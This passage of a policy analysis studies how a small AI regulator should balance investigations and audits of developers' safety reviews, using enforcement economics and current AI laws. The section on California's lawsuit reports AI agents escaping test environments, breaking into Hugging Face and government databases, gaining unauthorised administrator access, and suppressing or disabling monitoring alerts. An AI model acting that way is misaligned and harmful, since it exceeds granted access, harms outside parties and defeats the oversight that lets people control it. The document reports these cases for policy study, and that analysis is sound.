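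Economists have found the same pair of outcomes in models of crime and tax. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, say both can occur because tax inspectors, regulators and police forces cannot hire at short notice. Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, say the cause is that threats stop being credible when crime is high and the budget is limited. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives the example of a school class, where the same children with the same teacher may end up well or badly behaved because of a chance event at the start of the lesson. Under a new AI law, the chance event might be how many developers miss the first deadline.

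A regulator that looks only at its own activity can miss the problem, because its staff are fully occupied in both outcomes. The sign of swamping is a rise in missing reviews while the number of investigations stays the same. The regulator should therefore track the share of missing reviews that it investigates.

Acting early also takes fewer staff. Suppose every genuine review costs $5 million. While all forty developers comply, four auditors are enough to make a sham review cost as much as a genuine one, and one investigator can pursue any single developer that stops filing. Once all forty have stopped filing, the regulator would have to investigate half of them to make compliance worthwhile, which takes 15 people. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a similar problem with fines. An inspector can lower the fine for some time with little effect before crime suddenly jumps,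 and restoring the old fine is then not enough to bring crime back down.

A regulator funded by fees from developers that file reviews would also lose income as more of them skipped filing. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, studied this kind of funding for tax enforcement. They found that it can create two stable outcomes when it pays for measures that change people's incentives, such as fines. A fixed budget never does so in their model, but the model leaves out swamping, since a given budget catches each offender at the same rate however many there are. They also found that a rescue budget only slightly above the minimum takes a very long time to work, and that quadrupling the excess near the minimum halves that time.

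### Restoring compliance one group at a time

A swamped regulator may not need more staff if it announces whom it will pursue first. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) shows why this works for taxes. If a tax office picks at random among people who have not paid, either everyone pays or nobody does. If it pursues them in a published order, those at the top know that it will reach them, so they pay. The next group can then see that it has moved to the top, so it pays too.

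With forty developers skipping safety reviews, the AI regulator could name the first eight it will investigate and give them a deadline. Skipping would then cost each of them $10 million instead of $2 million. Once those eight filed their reviews, the regulator could make the same threat to the next eight. Some of the new reviews would be shams, so the regulator would have to move staff to audits as the reviews arrived.

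Kapon and colleagues tested the method on 13,432 people who were late with property taxes in a district of Lima. The district could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month. In half of the sample, officials gave a small group at a time a clear deadline, on average six weeks away. Over five months, officials collected 9.2 per cent more from this half than from the other, or 7.5 per cent more after correcting for a few large payments. The number of seizures was almost identical, at 533 and 531.

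The experiment also showed that people took time to pay, so it made sense to threaten about twice as many people as the district could handle at once. A safety review may take months, so a regulator that waited for each group of eight to finish would need years to get through the list. People in the lowest priority group became slightly less likely to pay, so developers far down a published list might decide to wait. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023) proposes a similar method for traffic fines in large cities, where there are far more minor offences than officials can process.

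Bond and Hagerty suggest another remedy, which is to reduce the penalty for the less serious offence. This tempts some people who would otherwise obey the law, but it also gives serious offenders a reason to commit the lesser offence instead. In their model, some reduction is always worthwhile during a crime wave, but it often does more harm than good when crime is low. If many developers were skipping their safety reviews, an AI regulator could temporarily cut the penalty for a thin but truthful review, then restore it once most developers were filing reviews.

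### How a long silence weakens deterrence

Developers also learn from not being audited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* describes two kinds of inspector. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and even at low effort it completes audits more often than the constrained one. The firm sees whether an audit takes place in each period, but not which kind of inspector it faces.

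In one of the paper's numerical examples, the constrained inspector has a 2 per cent chance of completing an audit in each period. The functioning inspector has a 20 per cent chance with low effort and an 80 per cent chance with high effort. The firm initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If it assumes a functioning inspector always makes a high effort, its beliefs change as follows.

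| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Audit rate it expects next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 41% |
| One missed audit | 83% | 15% |
| Two missed audits | 96% | 5% |
| Two missed audits, then a clean one | 38% | 51% |

With the example's penalties, a firm that thinks only about the current period breaks the rules when it expects an audit rate below 22 per cent, so one missed audit is enough for it to break them. A more patient firm complies for longer, because detection ends the relationship and any chance of future gains.

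More effort can't solve the problem once the firm is this pessimistic. A functioning inspector may work at its 80 per cent rate throughout, but the firm sees only the missed audits and attributes them to a lack of capacity. The paper calls this combination of full effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap. A clean audit can interrupt the trap, but it also makes the firm look more honest, so the inspector may have less reason to try hard afterwards.

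The theorem shows that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap, but not that such a run is likely. If the firm and the inspector value each period 10 per cent less than the one before, the paper's proof guarantees the trap only after 575 missed audits in a row. The figure is so large because the proof must also show that the inspector makes full effort, whatever strategies the two have followed. Twelve missed audits are enough for the firm to start breaking the rules. The theorem also assumes that a finding ends the relationship, whereas an AI developer would usually pay its fine and stay in business.

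The danger to an AI regulator is still plausible because most developers are rarely audited. At the baseline rate of 7.5 per cent a year, about two-thirds of developers would go five years without an audit even if the regulator kept its promise exactly. A developer that knows only its own history cannot tell whether the regulator has stopped auditing. If the regulator publishes every completed audit, including those that find no problems, each developer sees three audits a year instead of waiting many years for its own.

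Steady audit capacity also helps. The paper compares inspection systems with the same average audit rate at full effort but different drops in that rate when the inspector is constrained. After a run of missed audits at full effort, firms expect more audits from the system with the smaller drop. In one example, the smaller drop reduced expected losses over two periods by less than 0.2 per cent, so the paper supports the direction of the effect more than its importance. A regulator can apply the idea by keeping a few audits going every year, even when a large investigation takes most of its staff.

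### Counting cases and findings

A government will want to know whether its AI regulator is doing well, and the easiest thing to count is completed cases. In the baseline with forty developers, the best split produces seven investigations and three audits a year, or ten cases. If the regulator put everyone on audits, it could complete 24 cases, but the threshold would fall from $1.75 million to zero.

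Counting penalties has a different drawback, which is that it favours easy cases. An official who needs five penalties by December will pursue late paperwork, which is easy to prove, before a case about a sham safety review, which might take a year and end in an appeal. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models police officers who divide limited effort between guarding places and investigating crimes. It drops the usual assumption that officers act only in the public interest, and examines how their rewards affect the number of innocent people punished and criminals left free. An AI regulator's staff face a similar choice, and may favour the work that leads to promotion.

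Frequent inspections can also look more effective than they are. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) used people posing as customers to check on vendors who illegally sold hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the violations these shoppers found by about three times as much as predictable ones did. Vendors inspected once a week improved more than those inspected twice a week. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable. An inspector who counted visits, or relied on what was on display, would have thought the law was best enforced in this group.

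A low number of findings is equally hard to interpret. Suppose auditors pick ten of forty reviews at random. They will find 0.9 shams on average if four of the forty are shams and they recognise 90 per cent of those they examine, but also if 24 are shams and they recognise only 15 per cent. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* identifies a related problem in long records. Firms that have gone years without a finding include both honest firms and dishonest ones whose inspectors lack the capacity to audit often. Among the dishonest firms still without a finding, the share with such inspectors rises over time.

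The regulator can tell these explanations apart by planting shams among the reviews its auditors check, as suggested earlier. If the auditors catch most of them, a low number of findings from random audits suggests that few filed reviews are shams. A government should therefore judge the regulator by the share of missing reviews it investigates, the share of filed reviews it audits and the share of planted shams it catches. The regulator could make the planted shams too easy to catch, so someone outside the audit team should build them.

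### Paying auditors who find nothing

Rewarding findings also causes trouble when auditing works. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market with fifty auditors and fifty AI companies. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or use poor ones, which never do. Good methods reduce its profit by one unit. Companies see which methods an auditor uses before they decide how safe to be, but the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones.

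The paper compares two ways of paying auditors. Under "adversarial" incentives, an auditor earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Under "vigilant" incentives, every auditor is paid, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives auditors' profits when the payment is 1.2 units, as in the paper's main example.

| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
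|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always stay safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never stay safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Auditing can change behaviour only in the first row. A good auditor deters the companies there, so it has nobody to catch and never earns the bounty. In the model, auditors who work for bounties stop investing, and companies are as unsafe as they would be without auditors. Under vigilant incentives, only good auditors keep their payment, so many auditors invest and risk falls.

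But not all of them do. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the second row, a poor auditor keeps its payment without doing the work. Auditors then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies ignore auditors altogether, as in the third row, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make good auditing worthwhile. It would have to be about 2.8, so restoring deterrence costs more than maintaining it, as with swamping.

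The model has not been tested on real auditors, and its market has many more companies than the one for the most advanced AI. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies to around ten, the incentives helped less. They also compared the market with a government that audited companies directly and was equally good at detecting unsafe ones. The government reduced risk more, but it held companies back when the risk was low and faster progress would have been worth it.

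Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what auditors missed. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million for an audit and can save $500,000 by doing it badly. If losing the fee is the only sanction, doing it badly pays unless the government discovers at least half of the sham safety reviews that get past the auditor. If the government discovers only a fifth, the auditor has to lose $2.5 million for each one discovered to remove the profit from bad audits. A regulator that hands its audits to private firms therefore still needs its own experts.

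The same logic applies inside the regulator. If managers promote only the auditors who expose sham reviews, the best auditors will want to leave as soon as developers start reviewing safety honestly. Managers can instead reward auditors for the quality of audits that find no problems, and check that quality by having a colleague repeat part of the work.

### Auditors whom developers choose

These incentives get worse when the developer pays the auditor. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably.

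AI Frontiers criticises proposals with this conflict of interest, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Because developers are the customers, competition between auditors may favour the most lenient ones instead of raising standards as intended.

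The White House's agreement with six AI companies has the same weakness. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the one-page accord promises "four layers of controls and audits", including audits by an external firm, and that President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions could look for another auditor. Fortune (2026) notes that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing a safety test. An independent auditor hired only to check whether the developer ran the test properly can't correct a test that is too easy.

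A regulator can look for developers that change auditors after a critical report, and for auditors that gain clients while reporting unusually few problems. Either pattern may have an innocent explanation, so the regulator should check by repeating some of those auditors' work. If it finds sham reviews that they approved, it can take over the choice of auditor, as the regulator did in the Gujarat experiment. Until it has checked a private auditor in this way, it should not reduce its own audit rate because that auditor has approved a review.

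### When to move staff from one activity to the other

Even a well-chosen split goes out of date as penalties change, AI makes sham safety reviews easier to produce, and new developers enter the market. The table lists the observations that should prompt a regulator to reconsider its split.

| Observation | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More reviews are missing, but random audits find no more shams | Skipping has become the cheaper offence | Move staff to investigations |
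| Random audits find more shams, but few reviews are missing | Faking has become the cheaper offence | Move staff to audits |
| Auditors catch fewer planted shams | Developers have learned what auditors overlook, or the auditors are rushed | Improve the audits, or do more of them |
| A convincing sham costs less to produce | AI does more of the writing | Move staff to audits |
| A filing duty or a higher no-review penalty takes effect | Skipping has become more expensive | Move staff to audits |
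| Missing reviews and shams both increase | Genuine reviews cost more, or developers expect less enforcement | Seek more staff or higher penalties, and publicise completed cases |

With only forty developers and a few audits a year, one more sham or two more missing reviews could be chance. The regulator should treat such counts as a warning and base its decision on the cost of each offence to a developer. Twice a year it can estimate

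cost of skipping = share of missing reviews investigated × no-review penalty

cost of a sham = price of a convincing sham + share of reviews audited × share of planted shams caught × sham penalty

Two of these numbers come from the planted shams, because the people who build them can record what they cost. If the two results differ by more than a fifth, the regulator moves half of one person's time, or less if that would be too much, towards catching the cheaper offence, and then waits for the next review.

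Suppose the regulator starts from the best baseline split, with 5.25 people on investigations and 0.75 on audits, and AI cuts the price of a sham from $1 million to nothing. Skipping still costs a developer $1.75 million, but a sham now costs $750,000. At its first review, the regulator moves half a person to audits, so skipping costs $1.58 million and a sham costs $1.25 million. At the second, it moves another quarter of a person, and both cost $1.5 million, which is the best it can do with its staff.

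The rule uses the shares the regulator achieved, not the ones it planned, so it can also reveal swamping. If missing reviews double and the number of investigations stays the same, the estimated cost of skipping halves. But when most developers skip reviews, moving half a person's time will achieve little, and the regulator should announce an order of priority instead.

Fixed dates for these reviews help the regulator keep its promises. If it changed the split after every scandal, developers could not rely on the rates it had announced and might expect audits to stop whenever a big case began. They could well be right, because audits in the baseline take only three-quarters of one person's time, which is easy to borrow for an urgent investigation. If nobody replaces that person, developers can file sham safety reviews without risk.

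## Applying the method to the AI laws in force

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models plan for serious dangers and document what they find. The US federal government has no such law, but six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The best split between investigations and audits under each regime depends on whether the regulator can see that a review is missing, how much protection a review on file gives, and how the penalty for skipping a review compares with the penalty for faking one.

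### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

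The Act doesn't require developers to submit these evaluations unless asked. Developers commit to submitting them unasked when they sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is one way to show that they comply with the Act. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that the Code calls for a detailed Model Report when a developer puts a model on the market. The AI Office can see at once if a signatory's report is missing, but it has to request evaluations from developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, which refused in 2025.

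The Office has strong powers when it makes a request. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the developer did no evaluation, gave misleading answers or refused access to its model, so the Act doesn't clearly penalise faking an evaluation more or less heavily than skipping one.

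For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If the Office audited one Model Report in ten, caught every sham among those it audited and imposed the full fine, a sham would cost that developer an average of €30 million in fines, plus the cost of producing it. Filing nothing would be far riskier. A missing report breaks only the voluntary Code, but the Office would notice and ask for the evaluation that the Act requires, which the developer would not have. For signatories' released models, the Office should therefore put nearly all its effort into audits, as in the earlier example of a filing duty.

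Signing the Code also brings some benefit. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a developer's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, and in guidelines published in July 2025 the Commission warned developers outside the Code to expect more requests for information. Neither text quantifies the benefit, so the value of *m* for the EU is unknown. It makes sense to send fewer questions to a developer that has already answered them. But if the Office also audited signatories less often, a developer could reduce its audit rate by signing the Code and filing a sham safety review.

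A regulator still needs to investigate models that developers use only inside their own companies. Kwon and Casper read the Act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Systems built solely for scientific research are narrowly exempt, but the limits of that exemption are untested. For models used only in-house, the main document on file is the developer's general safety framework, with no detailed report on the model itself, so an auditor who starts from Model Reports will not find a dangerous one.

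No case is known to have gone beyond the requests for information that the Office sent in August 2026.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those in which a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies that develop the largest models and have revenues above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

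This is a limited filing duty. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data, and that the law has no mechanism for independent verification. The law gives no official the power to test a model. The attorney general can use ordinary subpoenas and act on tips. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers can sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees. This protection covers only employees, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill.

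*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A sham review might count as two violations, a false statement and a breach of the framework. A missing review might also count as two if the framework promised one, so neither clearly carries the larger penalty.

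Both are small. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier example of a filing duty, $10 million penalties gave a threshold of $7 million. With $1 million penalties, the threshold is $1 million, and the auditors add nothing because a developer that files nothing loses at most that amount. Audits become useful again if shams get cheaper. If a sham costs $100,000 instead of $1 million, six auditors raise its expected cost to $700,000, which becomes the threshold. A genuine review of a leading model, counting delay and fixes, probably costs far more than any of these thresholds, except perhaps the $7 million one.

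Lawmakers also narrowed the ban on false statements. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an exemption for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This rightly protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a developer with a doubtful review argue that the exemption covers its statements.

A bigger difficulty is that the state judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote. If a developer promises weak tests and runs them, it has not violated its framework, so neither investigators nor auditors can act against it. Promising demanding tests creates a legal risk, so the law may encourage developers to make vague promises.

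The first public dispute under SB 53 was about this issue. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first to receive that rating. According to the Midas Project, this rating meant the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

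OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this model could not. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also accepted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

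This is a question for a review audit, since nobody disputed that OpenAI had done a review. The Midas Project raised it from published documents at almost no cost to the state, but settling it would take someone who could examine the proxy tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often have good reasons for such silence, but other developers learned nothing from it about how likely an audit was.

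SB 53 gives developers no credit for a safety review. California added some credit in September 2026 with two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that audits are optional but can reduce a developer's liability for harm. The credit goes to a review that an outsider has checked, which is safer than crediting any review on file. How much an audit reduces liability will probably depend on the courts. If the reduction is large, the state will need people to check the auditors.

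### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are close to California's. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must register with the state. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the law and, as in California, no independent check of what developers file.

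Registration helps the state find the "ghosts" of the earlier tax models, because the state can compare the register with the list of companies known to train large models. Registration does not reveal which models a registered company keeps for itself. Both states also apply some duties only to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

When she signed the Act, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whether the developer failed to file or made a false statement. This works a little like Harrington's watch list, since a developer that the state has already caught faces a higher maximum penalty the next time. For a first offence, the threshold can't exceed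 about $1 million, as in California.

A developer that sells in the EU, New York and California faces penalties under all three laws, and the EU's largest fine would far exceed the other two. New York and California might therefore deter more by passing evidence to EU regulators, if confidentiality rules allow it, than by bringing small cases themselves. Their own fines matter most for models that a developer never offers in the EU.

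### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes it as part of a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight. The companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

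A company that hires no auditor breaks a promise but pays no fine. In the model, the no-review penalty is zero, and so is the threshold, however the government uses its staff. In practice, a company that embarrassed the president might lose federal contracts or goodwill, which could hurt it more than a fine in California would. But that kind of penalty depends on politics, and a developer can't easily predict it.

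A company that announces an independent audit and never has one may be deceiving its customers, which general consumer law already forbids. The accord could therefore make falsely claiming an audit riskier for a company than not having one. This encourages honesty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

### Which way each regime pushes the split

| Regime | Can the regulator see that a review is missing? | Credit for a review | Larger penalty | Where effort should go |
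|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, developers that signed the Code | Yes, for models on the market | Some, of unknown size | Neither, same cap | Audits, with some investigation of internal models |
| EU, developers outside the Code | Only after asking | No clear credit | Neither, same cap | Requests for documents, then audits of the replies |
| California | Yes, but only summaries | None under SB 53, and possibly some for an outside audit | Neither, $1 million per violation | Audits if shams are cheap, but higher penalties would help more |
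| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, but only summaries | No clear credit | Neither, $1 million and then $3 million | As in California |
| White House accord | Probably, if companies name their auditors | None | No fine for either, though false claims may break other laws | Too unclear to say |

The three laws strengthen the case for spending more effort on audits, mainly because they make missing reviews visible. Penalties have little effect on the split because each law sets the same maximum for deception and neglect. That could change if regulators in practice fine deception more heavily.

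### California's case against OpenAI

The best-documented enforcement case so far began with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The attack involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

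SB 53 was little help. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). While the bill was before the legislature, lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable, and the break-in at another company's servers, however serious, caused neither.

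OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct by a model that could both bypass another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

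A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in September, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees.

Bonta's two claims rest on older, general laws. The first is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems, breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that such tests could harm companies, public bodies and people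 online more than they benefit society.

Beyond the attack itself, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that agents entered foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This self-reported figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

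The case is only partly about whether a safety review was genuine. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but did not follow its own policies. A review that a developer did not run as described is a sham under the definition used here. But the two claims don't require the state to show that OpenAI invented a test result or chose tests that its models were bound to pass. Tests in a leaky environment can even be very good at finding hazards, as this one was. The complaint is closer to an allegation that OpenAI tested dangerously, misdescribed how it tested, and continued after warnings.

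The last of these allegations matters most for the model, because a genuine review includes acting on what it finds. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If the state can show that staff had reported such problems before July and managers went ahead anyway, it will come close to proving that the review was a sham.

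There may be a more direct way to answer that question. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, mentions a binding agreement that OpenAI made with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee's records would show what it knew about the test environment and whether it ever stopped anything.

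OpenAI denies that it has been careless or secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins by their models, which supports his point about the industry. That point is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring. NPR reports that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers thought important.

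The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on any of this.

If the state wins, the size of the fines will depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, but could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if it counted people who read a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld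 about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. General consumer law may therefore expose developers to far larger penalties than SB 53 does, but the amount can't be known in advance.

Private groups are using the same law. Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Fund and three other advocacy groups are seeking court orders, not damages. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to show that they lost money or property, so the case may fail early. If it survives, it could make the companies' internal documents public without using state staff.

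The lawsuit also gives some idea of how much work an investigation takes. The first page of the complaint lists eight of Bonta's lawyers, though they surely have other cases, and after months of work the state still says it lacks detailed information about most of the incidents. An auditor who had compared OpenAI's assurances with its monitoring records in the spring might have found the gap before the attack and with much less work, but no law required OpenAI to let an auditor in.

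### How many people auditing would take

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. The AI Office has 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and has asked for 38 more posts. California's law sets no staffing level, and neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published how many people work on it. New York's new office does not appear to have published a figure either.

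The estimates in earlier sections allow a rough check on this. Auditing a review for one type of hazard takes a specialist about 21 weeks. The EU's Code names four types that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A full audit therefore takes about 84 weeks, or nearly two working years. If twelve developers each release a major model every 110 days, they produce about forty reviews a year. If the 36 people in Brussels spent half their time on audits, they could do about ten full audits a year, an audit rate of 25 per cent.

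At that rate, a sham would cost the developer with €10 billion in turnover an expected €75 million in the best case, where the auditors caught every sham they audited and the Commission imposed the largest possible fine. That would probably deter many shams. If the auditors missed half of the shams and the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be €3.75 million, and auditing every review would raise it only to €15 million. The Office's first fines may therefore matter as much as hiring its next 38 staff.

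California would need about 19 specialists to do the same ten audits. With a $1 million penalty, their work would add at most $250,000 to the expected cost of a sham review. Hiring them would be hard to justify before the legislature raised the penalty cap.

Stein and colleagues' estimate is larger partly because they wanted public bodies to go beyond checking reviews and carry out the most safety-critical model evaluations themselves, with deep access to the models. The estimate is also two years old. AI agents can now read test logs that would take people months, which reduces the number of staff needed, but developers release models more often and use more of them internally, which increases that number. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

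### Whether private auditors can fill the gap

Supporters of private auditing argue that governments will never hire enough specialists, because developers pay so much more. Private firms can match those salaries and charge developers for the work. At the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit with access to internal records, checking all forty reviews would cost about $40 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors of California's auditor laws, argued for using outsiders because "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

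California's rules address some of the conflicts of interest that weaken private audits. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not check its own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports and evidence for ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials.

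Sceptics reply that there are too few qualified auditors to regulate. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the industry time to grow, and the final law dropped the requirement. Registration under AB 1405 becomes compulsory in January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), although Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to move some deadlines forward by about a year. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still being developed. If each state did the same, the few qualified auditors would spend time meeting different standards.

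The more serious objection is that a private auditor can find a sham review without the developer being penalised. An auditor cannot fine its client or issue a subpoena. Suppose that private auditors check every review and recognise 60 per cent of shams, but that the regulator hears about only a fifth of those. A developer with a sham review then has a 12 per cent chance of a penalty. The AI Office could produce about the same chance by auditing 20 per cent of reviews itself with equally good auditors. If the law required private auditors to report every suspected sham to the regulator, the chance would rise to as much as 60 per cent with no extra audits. Some auditors might then look less hard, however.

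Stein and colleagues proposed a division of labour that fits both arguments. Private firms would audit companies' governance and security, and test models from the outside, under public supervision. Public bodies would take part directly in the tests that need access to a model's inner workings, where the information is most sensitive and a mistake could do the most harm. This is probably the best arrangement available to a small regulator, provided the regulator chooses the private auditors itself, receives their full reports and repeats some of their work.

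California may go further by placing state-credentialed auditors inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, an option raised in Newsom's executive order of 18 September. They would resemble the assessors already embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, except that the state could set the terms of access. The order does not specify who would pay the auditors or whether they would have to tell the attorney general what they found.
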